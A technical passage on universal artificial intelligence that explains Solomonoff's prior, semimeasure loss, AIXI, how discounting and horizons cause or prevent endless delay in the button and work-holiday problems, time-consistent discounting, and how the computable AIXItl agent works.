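# Time-Bounded Solomonoff Induction and Endless Delay in AIXI-Style Agents

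## Agents, histories and the universal prior

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent, which acts, receives numerical rewards and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. It combines sequential decision theory, which describes how to act when the probabilities of outcomes are known, with a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s for cases where they are unknown. Solomonoff's method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight.

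No computer can run AIXI, because that would require running every program to its end. A working version has to stop programs early, which leaves it with descriptions of the future that end partway through. Its designer has to decide how to value these incomplete futures. This decision matters most for an agent that can always get slightly more reward by waiting, because it may wait forever.

### The cycle of action and percept

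*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two machines that take turns. In each cycle k, the agent writes an action, then the environment reads it and writes a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. A history is a finite or infinite sequence of these actions and percepts.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every finite history. An environment takes a history and the agent's latest action and gives the next percept, or a probability for each possible percept. This set-up places very few restrictions on the environment. A percept may depend on something the agent did a million cycles ago, situations may never repeat, and the agent may observe only a small part of what is happening.

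The agent wants a large total reward, the sum of the rewards from the current cycle k up to some cycle m. That last cycle m is the horizon. Hutter's illustration of why the sum matters is a run of chess games in which each cycle is one move and the only reward is a 1 for each game won. An agent that maximised just the next reward would play dreadful chess, since almost every move earns nothing. He keeps m finite, partly because the total may have no limit as m grows. (The usual alternative is discounting, which multiplies later rewards by shrinking factors so that an endless sum stays finite.)

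### A prior over programs

If the agent knew its environment, it could calculate the best policy. Usually it does not know, so it needs a probability for each environment it might be in. Solomonoff's method for assigning these probabilities is easiest to follow for prediction without actions.

Fix a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. It reads its program bit by bit and writes its output bit by bit, and it never erases what it has written. Now feed it coin flips in place of a program. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. Since n fair flips spell out any particular n-bit program with probability 2^-n, this comes to

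M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum counts each program once, excluding copies that only add useless bits to the end. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive the same weights from a principle of indifference, under which someone with no information should treat each successive bit of the code as equally likely to be 0 or 1.

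A toy machine with only four programs shows how this works.

| Program | Code | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 000000… |
| B | 10 | 1/4 | 010101… |
| C | 110 | 1/8 | 010, then nothing more |
| D | 111 | 1/8 | 111111… |

Before any data arrive, the four weights add up to 1. If the first symbol is 0, it eliminates D, and M(0) = 7/8. If the next symbol is 1, it eliminates A, which had the largest weight, and M(01) = 3/8. Learning happens only by elimination, so B and C keep their original weights, but B's 1/4 is now two thirds of the remaining 3/8, and C has the other third.

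The real prior does the same with infinitely many programs, and it learns well. When it predicts a sequence that some program can print, its error at each step is 1 minus the probability it gave to the symbol that actually comes next. Hutter bounds the sum of the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence by (ln 2)/2 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about 347. Because the sum is finite, the errors must approach zero.

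The weights depend on the choice of machine. Swapping one universal machine for another changes M by at most a constant factor, but Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that this is far from guaranteeing that the two machines make the same predictions. He reports that many people regard this as a main challenge for the theory.

### Programs that stop printing

On the toy machine, only programs B and C fit the data 010. B prints a 1 next, and C prints nothing more. So M(0100) = 0 and M(0101) = 1/4, which add up to 1/8 less than M(010) = 3/8. The difference is the weight of C.

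A semimeasure is a probability assignment that may fall short in this way: the values for the possible next symbols may add up to less than the value of the string so far. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss at that string,

L(x) = M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1),

and here L(010) = 3/8 − 0 − 1/4 = 1/8. Put as a prediction, the toy prior gives the next symbol a probability of 2/3 of being 1 and 0 of being 0, and it leaves the remaining third on no symbol at all. At every other string in the toy example the loss is zero. The real prior is much leakier. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, observes that for any string x there are programs that print x and then either halt or go on computing without printing anything further, so the loss is positive everywhere.

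No algorithm can reliably filter out programs like C in advance. For any program q, we can write a new program that prints 010, then runs q without printing, and, if q ever halts, prints 1s forever after. The new program prints without end exactly when q halts. A filter that identified the programs with endless output would therefore determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that anyone who lists the programs by algorithm for prediction must accept the defective ones along with the sound ones.

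Sterkenburg reaches the same conclusion by a diagonal argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose an algorithm could list all the computable predictors that always deliver a prediction, and no others. Averaging them, with a positive weight on each, would give a computable predictor P that learns every computable sequence. But one can construct a sequence that P never learns by computing P's probabilities at each step and writing down a symbol to which P gives at most 1/2. This sequence is computable because P is, so no such list exists. If the list also contains programs that may stop printing, the construction can fail, because whoever carries it out could wait forever for a prediction. Sterkenburg concludes that the semimeasure is "primarily a formal necessity", needed to get a class of hypotheses that an algorithm can list. On that view, one should be cautious about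 reading deep meaning into the missing probability.

One can define a filtered prior that leaves out the defective programs. In the toy example, it would contain A, B and D, with a total weight of 7/8. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, report that the real counterpart is harder to compute than M. M can be approximated from one side, whereas no computable sequence of estimates converges to the filtered prior.

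### Approximation from below

A function is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can produce, for each input, a sequence of estimates that never decrease and converge to the true value. M has this property. To estimate M(x), the algorithm runs all the programs in turns, a few steps each, and adds a program's weight to the estimate once that program's output begins with x. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) describes this method as dovetailing.

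Suppose that in the toy example A, B and D print one symbol every 10 steps, while C takes 20 steps for each of its three symbols. The estimate of M(010) stays at 0 until step 30, when B completes 010 and the estimate rises to 1/4. At step 60 C completes the same string and the estimate rises to 3/8, where it remains. Someone who saw the estimate of 1/4 at step 59 could not tell from it that it would rise again. Each estimate gives a lower bound on the true value but no upper bound.

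Estimates of a prediction can fall as well as rise, because a prediction is a ratio. The probability that a 1 follows 010 is M(0101) divided by M(010). Its estimate is 0 at step 30, jumps to 1 at step 40 when B prints its fourth symbol, and falls to 2/3 at step 60 when C catches up. Sterkenburg proves that the predictions of the real prior are likewise not lower semicomputable. They are only limit computable, meaning that the estimates converge but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

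This also explains why researchers often leave the loss alone. Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1 would remove it. In the toy example, this turns the 2/3 into certainty and ignores C. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that the rescaled prior predicts just as well as M, but Hutter points out that it is no longer lower semicomputable.

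### The definition of AIXI

To extend prediction to action, the interactive prior replaces programs that only print with programs that read the agent's actions and write percepts, one cycle at a time. Each environment program q again has the weight 2^-length(q). A history rules out every q that would have returned different percepts to the same actions. A policy that fits the history earns a total reward from the current cycle to the horizon when interacting with each remaining q. The sum of these totals, each multiplied by the weight of its q, is the policy's expected reward, up to a constant factor that does not affect the comparison between policies. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward under this prior.

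Suppose two environment programs are consistent with the agent's history, q1 with weight 1/4 and q2 with weight 1/8. A left lever gives a reward of 1/2 in both. A right lever gives 0 in q1 and 1 in q2. With one cycle to go, left scores (1/4 + 1/8) × 1/2 = 3/16 and right scores 1/8, so AIXI pulls left. With three cycles to go, pulling left first scores at best 9/16. Pulling right first scores 5/8, because the first pull reveals which environment is real and the agent can then pull the better lever for the other two cycles. So AIXI pulls right. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because it already explores when the information is worth more than the reward it gives up.

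With exactly two cycles left, the levers' scores tie at 3/8. A tie doesn't harm the agent, which may choose either lever, but it makes the agent's choice harder to compute. In the real model, the scores are infinite sums over programs, some of which may never return their next percept, and an algorithm can only estimate these sums in finite time. If two estimates keep getting closer, no stage of the calculation shows whether the true scores are equal or one is slightly larger.

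Hutter calls incomputability AIXI's major drawback. Leike and Hutter later proved that AIXI with an endless, discounted future is not even limit computable in its original formulation, so no procedure that keeps revising its answer is sure to settle on the right action.

### The button problem

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI beyond rewards. Their agent maximises expected utility, where the utility can be any function that assigns a number to each history and meets a continuity condition. They need the condition because some utilities have no best policy. Their example of such a utility is the simplest case of endless delay in AIXI-style agents.

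An agent has a button that it may press in any cycle. The first press, at cycle t, gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, and later presses give nothing. An agent that never presses gets 0. There is no discounting, so a reward counts the same however late it comes.

Pressing at cycle 1 pays 0, at cycle 2 it pays 1/2, at cycle 10 it pays 0.9 and at cycle 1,000 it pays 0.999. Putting the press off from cycle t to cycle t+1 always gains

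(1 − 1/(t+1)) − (1 − 1/t) = 1/(t(t+1)),

which is small but positive. So every press time loses to the next one. Never pressing is no answer either, since it earns 0 and a press at cycle 2 already beats that. That exhausts the possibilities, and no policy is optimal. Randomising doesn't help: take any rule for choosing the press time by lottery, shift every outcome one cycle later, and the expected payment goes up, unless the rule never presses at all.

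The agent in this example knows everything about its environment, so a better prior would not help it. Suppose that in every cycle it compares pressing now with pressing one cycle later. Waiting looks better each time, so the agent never presses and ends up with 0, the worst outcome available. This is endless delay, which some writers call procrastination.

The utility fails the continuity condition only at the history in which the agent never presses. A history in which the agent first presses at cycle 1,001 matches it for the first thousand cycles, but has a utility above 0.999, while never pressing has a utility of 0. However long the agent has waited, its record so far is consistent with both never pressing and pressing later.

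### Two reasons why a history may be unfinished

An unfinished history is a finite history after which a program has printed nothing more. In the toy example of prediction, where a history is a string of symbols, C's output 010 is unfinished because C will print nothing more, no matter how long it runs.

A running-time limit, which caps the number of steps each program runs, produces another kind of unfinished history. If each of the four toy programs runs for 65 steps, A prints 000000, B prints 010101, C prints 010 and D prints 111111. All four outputs break off, and B's weight of 1/4 is lost at 010101 just as C's weight of 1/8 is lost at 010. But B breaks off only because the cap stopped it. If the cap is raised to 650 steps, B's output breaks off at its 65th symbol instead, while C's still breaks off at its third.

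The toy prior loses 1/8 of its probability without a cap, but it loses all of it under any cap, however large, because no program can print an infinite output in a finite number of steps. The value of unfinished histories therefore affects only part of the calculation for an agent that uses the uncapped prior, but all of it for an agent that caps its programs.

The capped agent also cannot tell why its unfinished histories are unfinished. At step 65, B and C have both printed nothing for five steps. By the argument about halting programs, no general test can distinguish a program that is merely slow from one that will never print again.

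The distinction still matters for interpreting an unfinished history. If a program never prints again, one can read this literally as the hypothesis that the interaction ends there, which some authors describe as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter prefer to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and say they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. The literal reading has little support when a program was stopped early, because the next percept may be only a few steps of computation away.

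In the button problem, the value of a history cut off by the cap can depend heavily on how the history continues. If a program for the button environment runs until the cap stops it after 1,000 cycles, with no press so far, some infinite continuations of that history contain a press and are worth more than 0.999, while another with no press is worth 0.

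## 2000 to 2007: why an agent with no deadline delays its reward

Marcus Hutter encountered the problem of endless delay when he defined AIXI, because the definition requires a last cycle m and nothing in the theory determines m. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000) lists "the horizon problem" among its topics. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, December 2000) calls the choice of m the only significant arbitrariness in the model. Hutter wanted to set m to infinity but found he couldn't simply take the limit.

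In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter explained why an agent with no deadline delays its reward, in a passage headed "Immortal agents are lazy". He worked on the paper from 2000 until Springer published it in 2007.

### Work and holidays

In each cycle of Hutter's example, the agent either works or takes a holiday. Work gives no reward. A holiday cycle gives a reward of 1 if the agent has done enough work beforehand, and s consecutive cycles of work are enough for about the next s² cycles of holiday.

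It pays to do all the work in one go. Two separate stretches of a and b cycles buy a² + b² cycles of holiday, while a single stretch of a + b cycles buys (a + b)², which is 2ab more. So an agent with a lifetime of m cycles should work for the first s cycles and rest for the remaining m − s. It then earns the smaller of s² and m − s, since it can't use more holiday than it has bought or than it has time for. The first number rises with s and the second falls, so the best s makes them equal:

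s + s² = m, which gives s = √(m + 1/4) − 1/2.

For m = 110, the agent works for 10 cycles and then collects one reward in each of the remaining 100. Nine cycles of work would earn only 81 rewards, and eleven would leave time for only 99. An agent that alternated two cycles of work with four of holiday would earn 72.

A longer lifetime justifies a longer stretch of work:

| Lifetime m | Cycles of work | Total reward | Reward per cycle |
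|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 0.909 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.990 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999 |

Each of these plans is excellent for its own lifetime, but a problem arises as m goes to infinity. In cycle 50, the agent with a lifetime of 110 cycles is on holiday, but the agent with 10,100 cycles and all agents with longer lifetimes are still working. In any cycle k, every agent whose lifetime m is larger than k + k² is working.

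Hutter defined the infinite-horizon agent as one that, in each cycle, takes an action that remains best for arbitrarily large m. Such an action always exists if the number of possible actions is finite, and the definition needs no extra parameter. But in this example the action is always to work, so the agent never takes its holiday and earns 0, which Hutter calls "obviously the worst possible behavior". As m grows, the best plan matches the plan of always working for more and more cycles, even though the best plan's reward grows without limit and always working earns 0.

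Even an agent that knows the rule from the start delays its reward, so ignorance of the rule does not cause the delay. Hutter expects AIXI to discover the rule after some experimenting and then delay its reward too.

Taking the average reward per cycle instead of the total doesn't help either. A finite number of cycles has no effect on an average over infinitely many, so an agent could waste its first million cycles without lowering its average. In some environments the average also never converges, because it keeps oscillating.

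### A fixed lifetime

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, reduced the example to a single reward of (k − 1)/k for the first press at cycle k, which equals the button problem's payoff of 1 − 1/k. With a fixed lifetime m, the best time to press is cycle m. An agent with 1,000 cycles waits through the first 999, then presses and collects 0.999. As m goes to infinity, so does the best time to press.

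So a fixed lifetime prevents endless delay, but the agent may still wait until the last moment for a tiny gain. The designer must also know the lifetime in advance. Hutter doubts that this is realistic, because how long people are willing to run an agent often depends on how well it performs.

Hutter considered setting m to 2^(2^16), which is far larger than any real agent's lifetime but very short to describe. In the December 2000 paper, he points out that the proof that AIXI's predictions become accurate doesn't cover such distant horizons. The proof applies when the agent has already lived much longer than the stretch of future it is predicting, which never happens in practice if m is enormous. He thought that errors about the far future might largely cancel out, but could show this only for restricted environments.

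Hutter was unsure whether the choice of the horizon m would turn out to be a detail or a central topic for planning. The question was still open when he wrote *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009). He expected AIXI to be essentially independent of its parameters, including the horizon, but had no proof. An infinite m works for some special classes of environment, but AIXI's universal mixture belongs to none of them. Hutter nevertheless ranked this question last among his open problems by importance or interest.

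### A horizon that moves with the agent

The agent can also look ahead a fixed number of cycles, h. In cycle k, it counts the rewards from cycle k to cycle k + h − 1, and in the next cycle this window moves forward by one. Chess programs often similarly look a limited number of moves ahead, and a limit on computing time can create such a window without anyone intending it.

In the button problem, this agent never presses the button. With h = 2, it compares only pressing now and pressing one cycle later, and waiting always has the higher value, so in every cycle it plans to press in the next one.

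A longer window doesn't prevent the delay. With h = 1,000, the agent always plans to press 999 cycles from now, because the payoff is highest at the end of the window. The most short-sighted agent, with h = 1, does better. It doesn't consider the next cycle, so it presses by cycle 2 at the latest.

But a moving horizon doesn't cause endless delay in every environment where an infinite horizon does. In the work-and-holiday example, an agent with a window of 110 cycles first plans 10 cycles of work and 100 of holiday. After those 10 cycles of work, its window covers the next 110 cycles. Starting the holiday now would bring 100 rewards within the window. One more cycle of work would earn 121 cycles of holiday, of which 109 fit, so the agent works an eleventh cycle. Starting the holiday then would fill all 110 cycles of the window with rewards, and any further work would lower that total, so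 the agent takes its holiday.

The agent did change its plan, but only by one cycle. With a window of h cycles, it stops working after about √h cycles. The environments differ in what the agent loses by waiting. The button gives a reward only once, and a press at the end of the window counts in full, so the agent loses nothing by waiting. In the work-and-holiday example, each extra cycle of work replaces a cycle that could have been rewarded, and past some point more holiday no longer fits into the window.

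This may help explain why moving horizons have worked well in practice. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, observe that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth rarely have serious trouble of this kind, presumably because few strategic games have rewards like the button problem's.

### Geometric discounting

The most common form of discounting multiplies the reward at cycle t by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the agent survives each cycle with probability γ, the discounted total equals its expected total reward.

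With γ = 0.9, a first press at cycle t in the button problem is worth 0.9^t × (1 − 1/t):

| Press at cycle | Reward | Weight 0.9^t | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.810 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.729 | 0.486 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.656 | 0.492 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.590 | 0.472 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.349 | 0.314 |

With γ = 0.9, the best time to press is cycle 4, which is worth about 0.49. Waiting from cycle t to t + 1 multiplies the reward by t²/(t² − 1) and its weight by γ, so for t of 2 or more, waiting increases the value only while t² is less than 1/(1 − γ). That limit is 10 here, so the agent waits at t = 3, where t² is 9, and presses at t = 4, where t² is 16. As t grows, the gain in reward from waiting shrinks towards zero, but discounting still removes a tenth of the value each cycle.

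For γ = 0.999, the same rule makes the agent press at cycle 32, for an undiscounted reward of about 0.97. As γ approaches 1, the press is delayed without limit, so the designer can't escape discounting by making it ever milder. Hutter likewise notes that taking γ to 1 brings back the problems of taking m to infinity.

Geometric discounting also requires someone to choose a time scale. Hutter defines the effective horizon at cycle k as the number of cycles after which the remaining weight has fallen to half. With γ = 0.9 this is 7 cycles, and with γ = 0.95 it is 14, whatever the agent's age. For any fixed horizon, some task requires looking further ahead. Hutter remarks that 5 cycles are enough for tic-tac-toe but certainly not for chess.

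A limited horizon also discourages learning. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines whose average payouts it doesn't know. Hutter cites proofs that for every γ below 1, the best discounted policy can permanently settle on a worse machine. Testing the other machine means giving up reward now, and the benefit may come too late to make up for the loss.

### Weights that depend on the agent's age

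Hutter therefore looked at weights that fall as a power of time, such as t^(−α) with α above 1. A convenient example is 1/(t(t + 1)), because the weights from cycle k onwards add up to 1/k. That sum halves by cycle 2k, so the effective horizon at cycle k is k cycles. An agent of age 10 looks about 10 cycles ahead, and an agent of age 1,000 looks about 1,000 ahead. Hutter found this appealing because people of age k years seldom plan for more than the next k years.

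The agent always presses the button eventually, but the older it is when it finds the button, the longer it waits for a larger reward. Suppose that the payoffs start when the agent first finds the button, so a press in its nth cycle with the button pays 1 − 1/n. An agent that finds the button in cycle 1 of its life presses in its 2nd cycle with it, for a reward of 0.5. An agent that finds it in cycle 100 presses in the 8th, for 0.875, and one that finds it in cycle 10,000 presses in the 71st, for about 0.986.

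A growing horizon also gives a steadier valuation when rewards come in ever longer runs. Hutter considers a sequence of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, whose average tends to 1/2. Under geometric discounting, the horizon eventually covers little more than the current run. The value of the future, divided by the total weight still to come, therefore approaches 1 at the start of the runs of 1s and 0 at the start of the runs of 0s. With the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), this value settles at 1/2.

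Hutter thought power discounting might serve every practical need, but was uncomfortable building any such limit on foresight into a theory of ideal agents. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he favoured the weights 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number t. These weights have a finite sum and make the effective horizon grow faster than any computable function, but no algorithm can compute them exactly.

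### Which agents keep to their plans

In the button problem, the agent with a moving horizon makes a sensible plan in every cycle and then abandons it. The agent with γ = 0.9 plans at the start to press at cycle 4 and keeps to that plan when cycle 4 arrives. Lattimore and Hutter worked out exactly which discount schemes make an agent keep to its plans, a property they call time consistency.

They let the agent use a different list of weights in each cycle. In cycle k, it gives the reward at cycle t the weight d(k, t) and maximises the weighted sum of the rewards from k onwards. The scheme is time consistent if, in every environment, the plan that is best by the weights of one cycle is also best by the weights of any other, for the part of the future that both cover. Their theorem is that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a constant c(k) such that

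d(k, t) = c(k) × d(1, t) for all t from k onwards.

In other words, the agent may rescale its original weights as it ages, but it may not change their proportions.

If the weights of all future cycles change by the same positive factor, every plan's value is multiplied by that factor, so the agent ranks the plans as before. But whenever the ratio between two weights changes, some choice of rewards makes the agent reverse its preference. For example, suppose the weights of two future cycles start in the ratio 2 to 1 and later become equal, and the agent can choose between a reward of 0.6 at the earlier cycle and 1 at the later one. At first it prefers the earlier reward, by 1.2 to 1. Once the weights are equal, it prefers the later reward, by 1 to 0.6.

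A moving horizon fails this test because the cycle just beyond the window has weight 0 now and weight 1 in the next cycle. Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe human choices, also fails it. It gives a reward n cycles away the weight 1/(1 + κn), where κ is a constant. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 1 produce the same reversal. At first the $110 is worth about 3.4 and the $100 about 3.2, but thirty days later the $110 is worth 55 and the $100 is worth 100.

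| Scheme | Weight of cycle t, seen from cycle k | Time consistent? | First press in the button problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to cycle m | Yes | Cycle m |
| Moving horizon, h ≥ 2 | 1 up to cycle k + h − 1 | No | Never |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 0.9^t | Yes | Cycle 4 |
| Power | 1/(t(t + 1)) | Yes | Cycle 2 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 1/(1 + t − k) | No | Cycle 2 |

Power and hyperbolic weights have similar shapes, but power weights depend on the time since the start of the agent's life, while hyperbolic weights depend on the delay from the present. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent choice if the weights depend only on the delay from the present. This follows from the theorem because moving forward by one cycle must have the same effect as multiplying all the weights by a constant, so each weight must be the same fraction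 of the one before.

This also rules out the obvious fix for geometric discounting, raising γ as the agent gets older, because that would change the proportions between the weights and make the agent revise its plans. Power discounting lengthens the horizon without this side effect, and *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends it for that reason. However, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results for geometric discounting only to time-consistent schemes whose weights fall faster than a geometric sequence. Power weights fall more slowly, so the extension doesn't cover them.

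The hyperbolic agent in the table presses even though its scheme is inconsistent, so inconsistency alone doesn't produce endless delay. Small inconsistencies do little harm in any environment. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss by adding up the changes in the weights from one cycle to the next, plus a remainder for the distant future. Rounding errors therefore cause little loss, as does cutting off a consistent scheme at a large enough depth. In the button problem, even a very shallow cut is harmless. Consider an agent with γ = 0.9 that looks only two cycles ahead. In cycle 3, it values pressing now at 0.486 and pressing one cycle later at 0.492, so it waits. In cycle 4, the values are 0.492 and 0.472, so it presses.

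If an agent knows that its weights will change, it can treat its future selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter look for a policy from which no single self would gain by deviating. In their example, an agent with a window of two cycles faces the button problem, with payoffs that start at 1/2 in the first cycle and 2/3 in the second. Each self should wait if the next one would press. If the next one would wait, any later press falls outside the window, so the current self should press. This leaves two stable policies. One would press in any odd cycle and earns 1/2, and the other would press in any even cycle and earns 2/3.

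So the agent no longer delays forever, but it has to know exactly how its weights will change and have some way to choose between the stable policies. In this case, the first self can pick the better one. Lattimore and Hutter found that the general problem of choosing was surprisingly understudied, and they took this as another reason to prefer time-consistent weights.

### Whether discounting overrides the goal

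Every form of discounting is open to the complaint that it replaces the designer's stated goal. In the button problem, a press at cycle 1,000 is better by that goal than one at cycle 4, but the agent with γ = 0.9 presses at cycle 4 and gives up a quarter of the reward it could have approached by waiting. If rewards continue forever, the loss may have no limit.

The usual reply is that some asymmetry in time is unavoidable when we compare infinite sums. If one agent receives a reward of 1 in every even cycle and another receives 1 in every cycle divisible by three, the first seems better off, since after 600 cycles it has received 300 and the other 200. But both sequences contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can turn one into the other by rearranging the cycles. A rule that ignores the order of the cycles must therefore rate them equally.

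This is a good argument against complete indifference to time, but it doesn't justify discounting. We could prefer the first agent because its running total stays ahead, which takes the order of the cycles into account without shrinking any reward. The reply is also weak in the button problem, where the total never exceeds 1, so there are no infinite sums to compare. Running totals don't give us a best policy there either.

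Lattimore and Hutter allow agents without discounting, provided that the expected remaining reward tends to zero under every policy. They state that a best policy then exists. The button problem appears to be a counterexample. Under any policy, the agent either presses at some point and gets no reward afterward, or never presses and gets none. The condition therefore holds, but no policy is best because pressing one step later always earns more. Their proof seems to require the remaining reward to shrink at a common rate for all policies.

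Weights with a finite sum guarantee such a rate. With γ = 0.9, a first press at cycle 1,001 is worth almost the same as never pressing, so histories that agree for the first thousand cycles now have nearly equal values. A utility function can also have this continuity without discounting.

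## 2000 to 2016: limiting how long programs may run

Discounting determines how much each future reward counts, but the agent also needs the probability of each reward. AIXI takes these probabilities from the universal prior, which no algorithm can compute. From 2000 onwards, researchers worked on computable substitutes that limit how long programs run. Some stop every program after the same number of steps, while others let slow programs continue but give them less weight. Hutter's AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, combines a time limit with a search for mathematical proofs.

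### The plain cut-off

The simplest method estimates M(x) by running every program of at most L bits for up to T steps, then adding up the weights of those whose output begins with x. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) such programs, so the calculation always ends. With L = 20 and T = 1,000, it takes about two billion steps.

On the toy machine, program B (2 bits, weight 1/4) prints 010 by step 30, and program C (3 bits, weight 1/8) prints it by step 60. Now change program D (3 bits, weight 1/8) so that it prints nothing for a million steps. After that, it either starts printing 010101… or stays silent forever. The estimate of M(010) is then:

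| Steps T | L = 2 | L = 3, D stays silent | L = 3, D prints late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 60 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 1,000 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 2,000,000 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

Raising a limit never lowers the estimate, and the estimate approaches M(x) as both limits go to infinity. But the two versions of D behave identically through step 1,000, so the estimate at that point is 3/8 for both. That is already exact for one version and a quarter too low for the other.

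In this example, M(010) can't exceed 1/2, because A has already printed 000 and so will never contribute. Programs on a universal machine can be ruled out in the same way, but there are always some that have printed nothing yet, and no general test can determine which of those will print x later.

We also cannot calculate in advance how long to wait. If an algorithm could find limits L and T that bring the estimate within any chosen distance of M(x), we could compute M(x) to that accuracy by running the programs up to those limits. M is incomputable, so no such algorithm exists.

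### A capped prior for an agent

Hutter first applied the cut-off to the environments in AIXI's prior. He kept only those whose programs have at most l bits and take at most t steps, and weighted them by length as before. An agent with this prior should do well if the true environment is on the list or close to one on it. Hutter expected this in many classification and optimisation problems, but was less sure about strategic games, where the environment includes an opponent whose moves may take a long time to compute.

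The capped agent is computable but extremely slow. It has to consider every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon. With two possible actions, two possible percepts and a horizon 20 cycles away, there are 4^20 sequences, or about a trillion. The agent must also evaluate up to 2^l environments for t steps each.

An agent that knew its environment and searched all the sequences by brute force would need only 2^l times less computation. Hutter found this comparison unimpressive, because a chess player that uses brute-force search plays very badly if it must move in a reasonable time. He wanted an agent that could compete with any program of limited size and speed, including programs that use shortcuts. So he replaced the averaging over capped environments with a direct search for good programs to control the agent.

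### How AIXItl works

AIXItl limits the agent's own candidate programs to l bits and t steps per cycle. In each cycle, every candidate reads the history and prints an action and a number w, called its claim. The claim estimates the expected reward from now to the horizon if the candidate stays in control. AIXItl takes the action with the highest claim.

A useless program could win by claiming a million. AIXItl therefore admits only programs that provably never overrate themselves. For every cycle and every history, the claim must satisfy w ≤ V, where V is the program's true expected reward under the full, uncapped universal prior. The algorithm has a third limit, l_P, on the length of the proofs. It works as follows:

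1. Write out every string of l_P bits and check whether it is a proof, in a fixed formal system, that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs with such a proof.
2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. Change the remaining programs so that any program that fails to answer within t steps stops, claims 0 and gives an arbitrary action.
4. In each cycle, run all these programs on the history so far, continuing from their earlier computations.
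5. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, read the next percept and return to step 4.

Suppose one program would earn a reward of 0.9, but its highest provable claim is 0.2. A second would earn 0.5 and has a proven claim of 0.4. A third would earn 0.1 and claims 5 without a proof. AIXItl excludes the third program and follows the second, because the second has the higher proven claim of the remaining two.

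Each cycle takes on the order of t·2^l steps, because AIXItl may have to run 2^l programs for t steps each. The setup takes another l_P²·2^(l_P) steps. A proof about a program is usually much longer than the program, so the setup takes far more time than any reasonable number of cycles. The code for the whole procedure is still short, because it only has to contain the three limits and instructions for the search.

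Hutter proved that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program within its limits on length, time and proof. The comparison uses claims rather than actual rewards. After any history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any such program, because AIXItl always chooses the highest claim. The theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXItl earns at least as much reward, and in the example above AIXItl passes over the program that would earn 0.9.

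Hutter acknowledged this limitation. A program may act well but take too long to justify its actions, or its proof may be longer than l_P bits or not exist. He doubted that a program could make good decisions without some kind of justification, but accepted that the justification might not translate into a provable estimate of reward. He also noted that a program has to continue from where the previous winner left off, which can be as hard as taking over a stranger's chess game halfway through.

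### Claims from below

AIXItl accepts only claims that approach the true value from below. This suits the universal prior because V is lower semicomputable when rewards can't be negative. An algorithm can run the environment programs in turns and add each reward as it appears, weighted by the program's prior weight. Stopping at any step gives a lower bound on the best possible value and an action that achieves at least that bound.

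Hutter uses this to show that suitable candidates exist. His ith program runs the calculation for i steps, outputs the best lower bound found so far and takes the corresponding action. We can prove that none of these programs overstates its own value, and their outputs converge to the best possible value as i grows. As with M, no procedure approximates this value from above.

These simple programs count a reward as 0 until it appears. A more sophisticated program may do better by proving that a slow environment program must eventually give certain rewards, without running it that far. AIXItl can therefore take account of some rewards beyond the time limit, but it gives no credit for those it can neither compute nor prove.

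AIXItl can still delay its reward even when no program overstates the reward it would receive. The proof covers what a program would receive if it stayed in control, but AIXItl may switch programs in every cycle. Suppose the agent knows that it faces the button problem, where a first press at cycle k gives a reward of 1 − 1/k, and has no deadline. One admitted program presses at the next power of two (2, 4, 8 and so on), and another at the next power of three (3, 9, 27 and so on). Each program's claimed reward is exactly what it would receive if it stayed in control, and either program alone would press by cycle 3.

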